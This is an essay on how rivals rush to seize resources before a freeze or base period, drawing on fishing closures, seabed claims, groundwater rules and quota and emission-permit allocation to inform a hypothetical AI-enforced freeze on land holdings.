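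People in experiments usually spend more than the formula predicts. In *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014) had groups of four students divide a prize of 80 in proportion to what each spent. The formula predicts that each will spend 15. The students spent 23 on average, or 92 per group, which is more than the prize. When the cost rose with the square of effort, average effort was 17.7, much closer to the predicted 15.

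Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed experiments of this kind and found median overspending of 72%. According to Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, data from 30 contests indicate that overspending is worse with more contestants. Overconfidence could be part of the reason. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models players who overrate the effect of their own effort. In this model, more of these players enter and together they can spend more than the prize is worth, although very high overconfidence reduces effort again.

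The 72% may not apply to governments, which have more at stake than students and more time to think. Many of the experiments also awarded the whole prize by lottery, whereas two earlier studies that Chowdhury and colleagues mention divided the prize in proportion to spending and found little or no overspending. Still, the formula's estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high.

### Fishing before a closure

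Environmental economists call the first incentive, to use something before a ban, the *green paradox*. Norman and Schlenker (2024) illustrate it with Saudi oil, which costs about $8 a barrel to extract and sells for about $70. Owners leave some oil in the ground because they expect to sell it at a good price later. A law that limits future sales makes waiting less valuable, so they sell more now.

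*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* examines a US climate bill from 2009–2010. Oil futures prices fell on days when a prediction market rated the bill more likely to pass. The paper calculates that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2–4%. The bill failed, but Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, estimates from coal prices that the legislative process alone may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010, a very small share of US emissions.

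The clearest case of a rush comes from the Phoenix Islands in the Pacific nation of Kiribati, which closed a California-sized area of ocean there to all commercial fishing on 1 January 2015. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) used satellite data to measure how many hours boats fished there each day, and compared this with the waters around Kiribati's other two island chains. Those waters are 500 to 1,000 km away, contain mostly the same kinds of tuna, and stayed open to fishing.

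Fishing in the Phoenix Islands and in the comparison area followed nearly identical trends from January 2012 to August 2013. The earliest mention of a full closure that the researchers found dates from 1 September 2013. After that, fishing rose in the Phoenix Islands but not in the comparison area, and the increase over the sixteen months before the closure came to 130%. Once the closure began, fishing fell almost to zero. The extra fishing before the closure equalled the amount the ban prevented in its first year and a half.

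This is strong evidence for one place, but anything else that changed only in the Phoenix Islands in late 2013 would look the same in the data. The researchers checked sea temperatures and seasons, and neither explained the rise. They couldn't observe the fish stocks or what the captains expected. The figure of 1.5 years is based on fishing hours, and fish might take longer to recover if stocks were already low. The estimate could also be too small because Kiribati had given the area weaker protection in 2008, and the data, which begin in 2012, would miss any earlier rush.

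McDermott and colleagues also estimate that putting 30% of every major fishing area into closed reserves would temporarily raise the share of fisheries that are overfished from 65% to 72%. This assumes that fishers everywhere would react as strongly as those in the Phoenix Islands, in proportion to the area about to close. Nobody has tested that assumption, and the researchers expect the effect to vary with how well governments manage each fishery, so the 72% is better understood as an illustration than as a forecast.

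Meng, in a shorter account also called *The blue paradox*, still thinks the Phoenix Islands reserve was worthwhile, because the ban stayed in force well beyond the first year and a half. Fish can breed again once the boats leave, but a freeze on holdings lets whoever took land in the rush keep it for as long as the freeze protects it.

### No rush for groundwater in California

In 2014 California passed a law requiring local agencies to stop groundwater depletion by 2040 or 2042. Until then, most farmers could pump as much as they liked from under their land. Bruno and Hagerty (2025), in *Anticipatory Effects of Regulating the Commons*, tested whether farmers who faced larger future cuts were already behaving differently.

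The law divides the state into districts called subbasins, whose boundaries often follow county lines even though water flows across them underground. Two farms on opposite sides of a boundary can therefore have the same soil and water level but face different cuts. Bruno and Hagerty compared farmland within 15 km of the boundary in 73 pairs of neighbouring subbasins, before the law and again from 2020, when most of the local plans had become clear. They looked at new wells, new orchards and vineyards, and water use, which they estimated from satellite images of crops because most farmers don't have to report their pumping.

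They found no detectable change in any of the three. For wells, they could rule out a change of more than 0.006 per square mile a year, compared with an average of 0.043. They could also rule out all but very small changes in water use. The orchard result is less precise. They estimated that an extra 0.3% of land was planted each year, compared with an average of 1.1%, but the margin of error allows an increase of about 0.7%. The method also can't detect a response that was the same on both sides of a boundary. Orchards and vineyards expanded by nearly 50% across the state after 2014, but they expanded just as fast where the coming cuts were small as where they were large.

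Bruno and Hagerty favour the explanation that the cuts were ten to twenty years away and farmers discount the future heavily. In *How is SGMA affecting growers’ planting and drilling decisions?*, a summary for farmers, they expect any adjustment to come closer to 2040. They also consider that farmers might not believe the state will enforce the law, but appraisers report that it already affects land prices, and many farmers sit on the agencies' boards. Two opposite responses might also have cancelled out, with some farmers pumping more while they could and others avoiding investments that would need water later. In their model, though, the two effects can't cancel out for both investment and pumping at once.

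### Does open access prevent a rush?

Bruno and Hagerty also prove that a future limit on pumping does not cause a rush when thousands of farmers share an aquifer, which might seem reassuring for a freeze. A farmer with a private aquifer leaves some water in the ground because a higher water level makes pumping cheaper later. A future limit reduces that benefit, so the farmer pumps more now. But in an aquifer shared by thousands, no one farmer's restraint noticeably changes the water level, so each already pumps until the last litre is worth only what it costs to pump, whether or not a limit is coming.

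In the model, the extra pumping that a future limit causes is proportional to

1 / ((1 + *r*) × N)

where N is the number of farmers sharing the aquifer and *r* is the discount rate over the wait. As N grows, the extra pumping shrinks to nothing. If farmers can also invest in wells or orchards, expecting a limit may even make them pump less, because the investments will pay off less.

The rush in the Phoenix Islands seems to contradict this, since many fleets competed for fish that none of them owned. McDermott and colleagues suggest three reasons for it. Fleets may still have been entering the fishery, so profits had not yet fallen to zero. Kiribati sold a limited number of fishing days to some types of boat, which gave those boats a partial right to the fish. Fleets may have had an informal advantage in waters they knew well, and each fleet's fishing increased roughly in proportion to how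 much it had fished there before.

The result doesn't carry over to takings that earn permanent rights. Suppose that each unit taken before the freeze has a chance *q* of becoming a protected right worth R after T years. Someone using an open resource then keeps taking until

present benefit + *q* × R / (1 + *r*)ᵀ = present cost

where *r* is now the yearly discount rate. For example, herders might fence an open pasture until the last hectare yields 10 and costs 10 to fence. If fencing a hectare also secures a right worth 30 today, they will continue until a hectare costs 40. The new term doesn't depend on how many herders there are, and none of them needs to have been saving anything for later.

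In the contest model, more rivals make the rush worse. A hundred rivals competing for land worth 100 spend 99 between them, whereas a hundred farmers sharing an aquifer would barely react to a future limit. Boats that fish mainly to build up a catch record, and states that claim more sea before a deadline, behave like the rivals because they are trying to secure a larger share after the freeze. The groundwater result would apply to a freeze only if taking more beforehand gave nobody a larger share afterwards, for example because shares would be equal.

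### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

Secure owners can rush too. Under the US Endangered Species Act, a landowner may not damage the habitat of an endangered animal that lives on the land, but may cut down trees that no such animal has reached yet. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in pines that are usually more than seventy years old, and can travel up to fifteen miles to find a new home. Federal guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres of forest for each colony. Estimates of the timber income lost to one colony ranged from $30,000 to $200,000.

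Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied over 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. Owners were more likely to cut plots closer to existing colonies, and they cut the trees younger. All the plots were potential habitat, and no other endangered species there complicated the comparison. The study can't measure each owner's motive, but a 1996 National Association of Home Builders guide described keeping land unfit for protected species, calling this the "scorched earth" technique. McDermott and colleagues report that researchers have also observed people developing land early to avoid such rules.

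The woodpecker rule differs from a closure with a fixed date because an owner can avoid it altogether by cutting down the old pines that attract the birds before any arrive. A freeze on holdings could create a similar incentive if it protected only certain kinds of holder. For example, if an AI were going to protect communities living on their land on the baseline date, a state that wanted the land could drive them out beforehand.

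### Signs that a rush is coming

The clearest sign that a rush is coming is a freeze date that is close. Boat crews in the Phoenix Islands had sixteen months' notice, while Californian farmers had more than twenty years. But a distant date may only postpone the rush. In the contest with a twenty-year wait, five rivals spend about 12 in total if they act at the start. If they wait until five years remain, the prize is worth 62 and they spend about 50. They might act sooner if whoever takes a plot first is hard to dislodge.

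Very short notice also reduces the danger, because people need time to prepare a seizure. Meng therefore advises governments to close a threatened fishery as soon as possible after announcing the closure. A notice period of a year or two may be the worst choice, since it gives people enough time to prepare but is too short for discounting to matter much.

The longer the reward lasts, the more rivals will also try to take before the freeze, especially if they are patient. A right that lasts ten years is worth 61% as much as a permanent one at a discount rate of 10%, but only 18% as much at 2%. A patient government would therefore care a lot whether the freeze was permanent, while a company that needs profits this decade might care little.

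Cheap taking is a warning sign because rivals get more effort for their money, even though their total spending doesn't change in the simple contest. If each unit of effort costs half as much, the same spending buys twice as many patrols and border posts. Taking is cheapest where land is empty or a claim requires only paperwork. It can even pay for itself, as it did for forest owners who sold the timber they cut early.

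Finally, a rush is more likely if people believe that the freeze will protect what they take. That depends on whether they expect the AI to work and the rules to let late takings stand. Suppose people think there is an 80% chance that the freeze will hold, and a 25% chance that governments will give in and recognise claims made after the announcement. Late takings then have a 20% chance of counting, and five rivals together spend 16 to win land worth 100. If people become sure that governments will give in, the five rivals spend 64.

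## Claims to the sea after 1945 and before the 2009 seabed deadline

The evidence on how governments respond to an expected rule is rougher than the evidence on fishing fleets and forest owners, and much of it comes from claims to the sea. Coastal states have claimed large parts of the ocean floor in two waves. The first began in 1945, when the United States announced a new kind of right and other governments copied and enlarged it. The second peaked in May 2009, at a treaty deadline for submitting seabed surveys. Dozens of governments took part in each wave, but only the first wave changed how much seabed they were entitled to.

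### Truman's proclamation and its imitators

Before 1945, most governments accepted that a coastal state controlled a narrow belt of water, often three nautical miles wide, and that the sea beyond it was open to everyone. American officials believed that the *continental shelf*, the gently sloping seabed between the coast and the steep drop to the deep ocean, held oil that drillers would soon be able to reach. In a proclamation on 28 September, Truman (1945) declared that the United States regarded the resources of the shelf off its coasts as its own. The White House put the shelf's area at 750,000 square miles and described it as generally lying under no more than 100 fathoms (183 metres) of water.

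The claim was fairly restrained. It covered the resources of the seabed, left the water above open to ships, and promised to settle boundaries with neighbours on equitable principles. A second proclamation the same day claimed the power to create fishing conservation zones on the high seas. Dunlap (2021), in *Truman proclamations*, writes that the two proclamations set off "a chain reaction of maritime claims" around the world.

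Mexico claimed its own shelf a month later. In 1946 Argentina claimed both its shelf and the water above it. The seabed off Chile and Peru soon drops into a deep trench, leaving them very little shallow shelf, so the American formula would have given them almost nothing. In 1947 each claimed the sea out to 200 nautical miles (370 km), whatever its depth. In the Santiago Declaration of 1952, Chile, Ecuador and Peru jointly proclaimed sole sovereignty over at least 200 miles of sea and the seabed beneath it.

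The United States objected in 1948 to the claims by Argentina, Chile and Peru. But it had just extended its own rights by proclamation, so it was badly placed to argue that others could not extend theirs. The wider claims also led to clashes. In 1954 Peru seized several of the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis's whaling ships more than 100 miles off its coast, and Ecuador and Peru went on seizing American tuna boats for years.

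The claims helped to change the law. A committee of the American Branch of the International Law Association (1950) concluded that customary law now gave coastal states the continental shelf, because so many of them had officially claimed it over the previous ten years. The committee knew of no government that had protested against the principle. An arbitrator in an Abu Dhabi oil dispute reached the opposite conclusion a year later, so the question was still open. But governments could see that claims were becoming law, and that a state that claimed early would help decide what the law allowed. In the contest model of a pre-freeze rush, rivals divide a prize of fixed size, but here each new claim also made the prize easier to enlarge.

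### A limit that moved with technology

In 1958 a United Nations conference wrote the new right into a treaty, the Convention on the Continental Shelf. A state's rights over its shelf didn't depend on occupying it or proclaiming them, so no state had to hurry to build platforms to secure them. But the convention defined the shelf as the seabed next to the coast down to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that to wherever the depth "admits of the exploitation of the natural resources".

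This *exploitability test* set no outer limit on the shelf. Every improvement in drilling could extend it, and once machines could work at any depth, coastal states could argue that they had divided the entire ocean floor among themselves. The test resembled a rolling baseline, except that it moved as engineering improved rather than as time passed.

Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned in a speech on 1 November 1967 that technically advanced countries would be tempted to appropriate the deep seabed and put weapons on it. He proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind, with an international body to manage it for everyone.

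Two years later, the UN General Assembly adopted a moratorium in *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969). Until an international regime existed, states and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and no claim to any part of it "shall be recognized". The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States, the Soviet Union and most other industrial powers voted against. The Assembly can generally only recommend such things, so despite the word "bound", the countries best able to mine the seabed had no clear legal duty to obey a moratorium they had not agreed to.

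It is hard to tell whether the moratorium had any effect on mining, because although nobody mined the deep seabed commercially in the following years, nobody had the equipment to do it profitably. Even in July 2026, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) described deep-sea mining as "an activity never undertaken before". The ban on claims was more successful. In 1970 the Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind with no votes against, and a 1982 treaty made the ban binding on the states that joined it.

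The moratorium, however, applied only beyond the limits of national jurisdiction, and nobody had agreed where those limits were. A state could therefore take a stretch of seabed out of the moratorium by claiming wider jurisdiction. The conference that eventually settled the limits opened in 1973 and took nine years, and governments kept extending their claims in the meantime. Iceland announced a 50-mile fishing limit in 1972 and a 200-mile limit in 1975, and its patrol boats collided with British ships sent to defend the trawlers. The United States, which had once protested against 200-mile fishing zones, adopted its own in 1976. The moratorium did not prevent these claims, though it probably didn't prompt them either, since most of these governments were worried about fish.

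The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave every coastal state rights over resources out to 200 miles. This extended to all of them, with some changes, what Chile and Peru had claimed in 1947 over American protests. The zones cover more than a third of the ocean, and countries without a coast received none of their own.

### The ten-year limit

The 1982 convention also replaced the exploitability test. A state has the seabed out to 200 miles whatever its geology, and more if its land continues underwater beyond that. To draw the outer limit, surveyors first find the foot of the continental slope, where the steep drop levels out. The limit can lie up to 60 miles beyond the foot, or as far out as the sediment is still at least 1% as thick as the distance back to the foot. At 80 miles beyond the foot, for example, the sediment would have to be at least 0.8 miles thick, or about 1.5 km.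 The limit must also generally stay either within 350 miles of the coast or within 100 miles of the line where the water is 2,500 metres deep.

A state submits its data to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, whose 21 experts in geology, geophysics and hydrography make recommendations. Limits that the state sets on the basis of those recommendations are final and binding. Each state has ten years to submit its data, starting on the day the convention enters into force for that state.

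States softened this deadline twice. The convention entered into force in November 1994. According to the United Nations' *Issues with respect to article 4 of Annex II to the Convention*, the parties did not elect the Commission until 1997, and the Commission adopted its technical guidelines only on 13 May 1999. Pacific island states argued that governments had not known how to prepare a submission before then, and that many lacked the money and expertise. In 2001 the parties agreed that for any state already bound by the convention on 13 May 1999, the ten years would run from that date. This moved the earliest deadline from late 2004 to 13 May 2009. According to a United Nations press release, Yuri Kazmin, who chaired the Commission, told the 2001 meeting that a deadline, once established, should be final and binding on everyone.

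In June 2008 the parties decided that a state could also meet the deadline by sending preliminary information, which the Commission would not examine. According to the United Nations' *Cuestiones relacionadas con el trabajo de la Comisión de Límites* (2009), this had to contain a rough indication of the outer limits, a description of how far the work had got, and an expected date for the full submission.

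The table is based on the filing dates in that document and in the United Nations' *Submissions to the CLCS*, the Commission's public register.

| Period | Full submissions | Preliminary information |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2003 | 1 | 0 |
| 2004–2007 | 8 | 0 |
| 2008 | 7 | 0 |
| January–March 2009 | 4 | 0 |
| April 2009 | 9 | 6 |
| 1–13 May 2009 | 21 | 35 |
| Total | 50 | 41 |

56 of the 91 filings arrived in the last thirteen days. Nauru filed neither kind. It wrote on 12 May that it lacked the capacity and resources to comply, and reserved its right to claim an extended shelf later.

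### What the rush cost

In 2005 the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (2010) considered three scenarios, with 17, 28 or 50 states filing by May 2009, and called the third "too difficult to consider". The actual outcome was close to that third scenario. States had typically spent five to ten years preparing their submissions, and the materials for one of them weighed more than 900 kg. The Commission's experts worked part-time, and normally only three subcommissions of seven members worked at once. The Commission asked three times for its members to receive pay or expenses from the UN budget or under a wider reading of the convention, and the states parties refused each time.

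In 2010 the Commission forecast that it would finish examining Cuba's submission, the fifty-first in the queue, in 2030. Tonga complained that the ten-year limit was meant to speed things up and that a wait of up to several decades defeated that purpose. In 2011 the states parties asked the Commission to consider meeting for up to six months a year.

Cuba received its recommendations in February 2025, five years ahead of the forecast, but some submissions ahead of it in the queue still have none. The register shows recommendations for 34 of the 50 submissions made by the deadline. Maritimafrica's *Mauritius* reports one more, on 30 July 2026, for the seabed around the island of Rodrigues. That leaves about fifteen without recommendations after more than seventeen years. States have made another 48 submissions since the deadline, and the register shows recommendations only for Cuba's. At the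 average pace since 2009, the Commission would need until the 2060s to finish the rest, not counting revised submissions.

Submissions are also delayed for reasons other than the queue. Mauritius asked for a pause in 2016 to collect more data. The Commission also won't normally examine an area where states dispute the territory or boundary, and Völkerrechtsblog explains that a neighbour can use this rule to block a submission. Myanmar filed in December 2008, and the Commission has still not set up a subcommission for it.

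Until states fix their outer limits, nobody knows exactly where the common heritage begins. The International Seabed Authority (2026), which manages mining there, reported that only 20 of its members had deposited their limits by 31 March 2026. The United States, which never joined the convention, announced its limits in 2023 without going through the Commission. Russia rejected them at an Authority meeting in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Russia rejects U.S. unilateral expansion of continental shelf boundaries* (2026).

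### Why the deadline did little damage

Despite the backlog, the 2009 rush was far less harmful than the wave that followed the Truman Proclamation. The seabed a state was entitled to depended on natural features, such as the thickness of the sediment off its coast, which it could not change by hurrying or patrolling. Effort before the deadline therefore improved the evidence for a state's share without increasing the share it was entitled to.

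A state also did not gain by filing before its neighbours. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Secretary of Commission on Limits of Continental Shelf* reports that the Commission's secretary, Hariharan Pakshi Rajan, said so on the day of the deadline. Even a state that missed the date may have lost nothing. In 2001, several delegations had pointed out that shelf rights are inherent under the convention and don't depend on any proclamation, and others had pointed out that the convention sets no penalty for late filing. Nauru relied on the same idea in its letter.

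Geology limits these claims but leaves governments some discretion over how much to claim. A United Nations paper from 2001 used information from the treaty negotiations to list 33 countries with wide continental margins, whereas Rajan counted 69 countries that had filed something by the deadline. Better surveys could explain much of the increase, and some states probably filed as a precaution. But governments also choose which formula to use and how to interpret an ambiguous slope. *Disagreements between the Commission on Limits of the CLCS* (Woker, 2024) examines cases in which governments and the Commission disagreed about where a country's land ends underwater. The deadline was therefore safe partly because experts checked the claims. For example, the Commission sent Russia's 2001 submission back for more data.

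The deadline also brought some quiet disputes into the open. Malaysia and Vietnam filed a joint submission for part of the South China Sea on 6 May 2009. China protested the next day and attached a map with its nine-dash line, which encloses most of that sea. The disagreement was much older than the deadline, but the deadline forced all three governments to state their positions in writing at the same time.

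None of these protections existed in the first wave. A government could enlarge its entitlement by announcing a larger one, no experts checked the claim, and one that stayed silent risked leaving others to write the rule. Governments therefore had reason to act even without a deadline.

Governments planning a freeze could therefore use one date to decide what counts and a much later one for registering it. Suppose Ash and Birch agree that the AI will protect what each held in 2025, and give themselves until 2035 to file their maps. They would use the extra years to survey their land and search archives, since plots claimed in 2027 would not count. Without a deadline, many holders would probably never file, judging by how few states did before 2009. Holders who miss it should keep their rights, or the poorest and least organised will lose the most. The AI could check the maps much faster than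 21 part-time experts, but it could not settle who owns a valley by taking measurements, as it could with seabed sediment, because there is no agreed formula for ownership.

The earlier history also suggests that if a freeze bars claims to an unowned area, the treaty should mark the edge of that area on the same day, so that nobody can shrink it by redefining what they already own. It suggests too that the treaty should not define a holding by what its holder can exploit, because whoever had the best machines could then extend their limits fastest.

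### Coastlines that move

In the law of the sea, a *baseline* is a line on the coast, usually the low-water mark, from which a state measures its maritime zones. It is unrelated to a baseline date, but it raises the same choice between a fixed and a moving reference. If the sea rises and the low-water mark retreats, the 200-mile limit could retreat with it. A single inhabited islet in the open ocean can support a zone of about 430,000 square kilometres, all of which a state could lose if the islet disappeared. Anderson (2026) notes in *World Leaders Approve First UN Declaration On Sea Level Rise* that land makes up only 0.02% of Kiribati's 3.5 million square kilometres.

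In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice found that the convention does not require states to update their duly established charts or lists of coordinates when the sea rises. Many lawyers had assumed that baselines move with the coast. According to Verfassungsblog, the Court took into account states' existing practice, several governments' arguments for stability, and work by two expert bodies.

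Having no duty to update a chart is slightly different from having a right to keep the zone. The General Assembly closed most of that gap in a declaration it endorsed without a vote on 12 October 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *The UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise* (2026) explains that states "can accordingly maintain their maritime zones" despite rising seas, but may still update them. The declaration isn't legally binding, although the lack of opposition may strengthen the case that this is now the law.

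A fixed line seems fair to Kiribati, which did little to cause sea-level rise and depends on its ocean zone for income. It also spares neighbours from renegotiating boundaries every few decades. But a state can apparently keep its old line where the coast retreats and draw a new one where silt builds the coast outwards. Over time, this would enlarge national zones and shrink the common seabed.

The protection also covers only zones that a state has already established under the convention. A state that hasn't published its coordinates therefore has a reason to do so before its coast changes. This hurry is mostly harmless, since publishing a chart doesn't move the low-water mark. But a state might draw its line too far out to sea, and if nobody objected, the line could stay there after the coast had gone. Other governments would do well to check new charts while surveyors can still compare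 them with the shore.

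## Giving out rights by past use: fishing quotas and emission permits

No country could thicken the sediment off its coast by hurrying, but a fishing company can easily catch more fish. This matters when a government practises *grandfathering*, which means giving out rights according to past use or past possession. Officials choose a *base period*, the years whose recorded use decides how much each user receives. In the simplest version, which *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) writes as a formula for countries,

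share = own use in the base period / everyone's use in the base period

In fisheries, officials then set a total catch for each year, and an owner with 2% of the shares may land 2% of that total. Owners can usually sell their shares.

Governments have often used past catches as the baseline for dividing fishing rights. *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?* (Lynham, 2013) recorded how 158 large fisheries first divided their catch. Officials relied on catch records alone in 54% of them, and for at least part of the division in 91%. Only 6% used equal shares alone, and 3% used auctions.

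### Which years count

The table gives the base periods of four well-known schemes, as described by Lynham and in Shotton's *Case studies on the allocation of transferable quota rights in fisheries* (2001), a collection of reports by fisheries specialists.

| Scheme | First year | Base period | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, cod and other bottom-dwelling fish | 1984 | 1981–83 | Average share of the catch |
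| New Zealand, inshore fish | 1986 | 1982–84 | Average of two years the fisherman chose |
| Alaska, halibut | 1995 | 1984–90 | Best five of seven years |
| Alaska, sablefish | 1995 | 1985–90 | Best five of six years |

An invented fishery shows how much the rule matters. Established boats land 2,000 tonnes a year between them, and the government will soon limit the total to 1,000 tonnes. A newcomer lands 100 tonnes in one base year and nothing in the others. If officials average two years, the newcomer's record is 50 tonnes out of 2,050, which earns a yearly quota of

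(50 / 2,050) × 1,000 ≈ 24 tonnes

If they average seven years, the record shrinks to about 14 tonnes out of 2,014, and the quota to 7 tonnes.

| Rule | Newcomer's record | Quota every year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of two years | 50 tonnes | 24 tonnes |
| Best two of three years | 50 tonnes | 24 tonnes |
| Average of three years | 33 tonnes | 16 tonnes |
| Best five of seven years | 20 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
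| Average of seven years | 14 tonnes | 7 tonnes |

Because the quota lasts, even a small one can justify fishing at a loss to get it. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent right to 24 tonnes a year is worth the profit on about 240 tonnes today, so the newcomer could lose more than twice the normal profit on each of the 100 tonnes and come out ahead. With a seven-year average, the right is worth the profit on only about 70 tonnes, so the newcomer can afford to lose only about 0.7 times the normal profit per tonne.

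Letting people pick their best years makes a single good year count for more. The North Pacific council that designed the Alaska scheme accepted this because some owners had missed seasons through illness or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. A long base period can credit people who have already left, so the council required at least one landing between 1988 and 1990.

In all three countries, the base period was over, or nearly over, before most people could react to it. Iceland's fishing industry asked for quotas in early December 1983, and parliament passed the law on 22 December, with nine days of the base period left. The Alaska council ignored catches after 1990 so that nobody would start fishing just to obtain quota. Iceland later partly reopened its baseline. Between 1985 and 1987, owners could accept a limit on their fishing days instead of a quota, catch as much as they could on those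 days, and use those catches to raise their permanent share. Parliament had added this option to win enough political support for the scheme.

Averaging over the base years suits things that people can divide. A state that held a valley for one of seven base years could receive a seventh of the grazing rights, but it couldn't sensibly receive a seventh of the valley's town.

### Hardship and late arrivals

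Some users have a poor record of past use for reasons beyond their control. Iceland raised the share of any boat that had been laid up for major repairs or had joined the fleet after 1981, and an appeals committee made further changes. Alaska allowed no hardship appeals because owners could already drop their worst years, and fewer than 3% of applicants appealed for any reason. A family kept off its land by flood or war during the base years would need either an adjustment like Iceland's or the right to drop those years, as in Alaska.

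Late arrivals did worse. Alaskan owners who had fished for only one of the qualifying years received quota for about a fifth of that year's catch, and many sold up. Owners who started between 1991 and 1994 received nothing, although they caught more than 25% of the sablefish and 17% of the halibut in those years. Crew members also received nothing, partly because the government had no official record of who had worked on which boat.

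New Zealand's government introduced quotas in 1986, assuming they would not affect Māori fishing claims under the Treaty of Waitangi. A tribunal disagreed, and a long settlement followed. Māori now receive 20% of the quota for each new species, according to Lynham. The three-year base period was far too short to reflect a claim that went back to 1840.

Courts can also reject rules that reserve rights for past users. In 1998 Iceland's Supreme Court struck down a rule that limited fishing licences to boats already in the fishery in 1990 and their replacements, finding that it treated citizens unequally. Parliament then opened licences to every registered boat. But a boat still needs quota to catch the main species, so a newcomer has to buy it from someone who received it free or from a later buyer.

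### Does a base period cause a rush?

Bergland, Clark and Pedersen (2001), in *Rent-Seeking and Quota Regulation of a Renewable Resource*, model two countries that fish freely in one period and receive quotas in the next, in proportion to what they caught. An extra tonne caught now raises a country's share, but it also leaves fewer fish to share. In a simplified notation, an extra tonne changes the country's own quota by

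(1 − *g*) × Q/H − *g* × *k*

Here *g* is its share of the catch, H is the total catch now, Q is the total quota later, and *k* is how much Q falls for each extra tonne caught now. Since fish left in the sea can breed, *k* may be more than 1.

Suppose H is 2,000, Q is 1,000 and *k* is 1.2. A country with half the catch loses 0.35 tonnes of quota for each extra tonne it lands. Under the same formula, a boat with 5% of the catch gains about 0.4 tonnes, because other boats bear nearly all the damage to the stock. Small users are therefore the most tempted to build up a record. But in the model, even countries with large shares always catch more before the quotas than they would if each country felt bound to leave enough fish for the future, because quotas spread the later cut over everyone.

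Bergland and colleagues assume that both countries know the rule in advance and note that uncertainty about it would probably weaken the incentive. They leave open whether this mechanism explains much actual overfishing.

The growth of at least one fishery looks like a rush for quota. The National Research Council's *Sharing the Fish* (1999) reports that the catch of wreckfish, a deepwater species off the south-eastern United States, rose from 29,000 pounds in 1987 to over 4 million in 1990. The fleet grew from 2 boats to 80 with permits by 1991. Regulators later gave out half of the quota based on catches from 1987–90. But the fishery was new, and boats may have joined it to sell the fish rather than to gain a share of a future quota.

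Better evidence that people value catch records comes from Alaska. Hartley and Fina, who wrote the chapter on the scheme in Shotton's volume, report that fishermen now expect other fisheries to adopt the same method. A boat with a larger recorded catch therefore sells for more than a similar boat with a smaller one. This suggests that one grandfathering scheme can create an incentive to build up records for the next, though it doesn't show how many extra fish anyone caught.

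### Fixed and moving base years

Under *updating*, the base period moves forward, so this year's use affects future rights. Britain did this with fishing quotas until 1999. Each boat's allocation depended on its landings over the previous three years, so a tonne recorded in one year added about a third of a tonne to the allocation in each of the next three. Fishermen increasingly abused the system, for example by reporting catches from areas where they had not fished. The government then fixed the base period at 1994–96. It had already used the landings recorded in those years for the 1997 allocations, so nobody could inflate them any more.

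The United States used fixed years when it limited sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Congress passed the law in 1990 and based most permits on the fuel that each power plant had burned in 1985–1987. As *(Private)-Retroactive Carbon Pricing* (2022) notes, the allocation also took account of emission performance. In the first phase, from 1995, the basic formula was

permits = average yearly fuel use in 1985–1987 × a standard emission rate

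The standard rate was 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. A plant that had burned fuel containing 40 trillion British thermal units a year received permits for 100 million pounds, or 50,000 US tons. A plant that emitted more sulphur dioxide for the same heat received no extra permits, and neither did a plant that burned more coal in 1991.

With updating, by contrast, polluting now earns permits later. Suppose a permit costs *p*, each tonne emitted this year brings *a* free permits next year, and the company discounts the future at rate *r*. The real cost of emitting a tonne is then

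*p* × (1 − *a* / (1 + *r*))

If a permit costs €50, *a* is 0.8 and *r* is 5%, the company pays €50 to emit a tonne but gets back permits worth about €38 today, so it will skip any emissions cut that costs more than about €12 a tonne. A fixed cap still stops total emissions from rising, so the permit price rises until somebody makes the cuts. If only some companies receive updated permits, the others make needlessly expensive cuts.

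One argument for updating is that it can keep production from moving to countries that don't limit emissions. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reviews a study of US cement makers, who compete with imports from such countries. If American firms had to bear the full permit price, production could move abroad and total pollution could even rise. Updating based on output or emissions acts as a subsidy for producing at home. In the study, it benefited society overall when the damage from carbon dioxide exceeded $40 a ton, while auctions and fixed grandfathering caused the largest losses. But this argument applies poorly to borders, because land can't move to a country outside the scheme.

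### Why Europe moved away from free permits

When the European Union began trading carbon permits in 2005, governments gave nearly all of them away, largely on the basis of past emissions. Power companies made large windfall profits. If a permit sells for €20 and generating a megawatt-hour of electricity uses one, a company that generates gives up the €20 it could have earned by selling the permit, so it raises its price by up to €20 even though the permit was free. *Deep Decarbonization of Multi-Energy Systems* (2022) describes free allocation by past emissions as a transitional approach for this reason.

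Since 2013 most European power companies have had to buy their permits at auction. Many manufacturers still receive some free, but by *benchmarking*:

free permits = output × emissions per unit at efficient plants

If the benchmark is 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product, a factory that makes a million tonnes of product receives 700,000 permits. If it emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, it must buy another 300,000. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a proposal to apply emissions trading to AI companies, reports that benchmarking is now the most common way to give out free permits.

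Benchmarking stops rewarding the dirtiest factories but still rewards the largest. If officials update the output figure, a company can also earn permits by producing more. An AI could similarly give extra pasture to herders who had managed theirs well, but a benchmark for good use wouldn't help it decide who should own a house.

### Gases made to be destroyed

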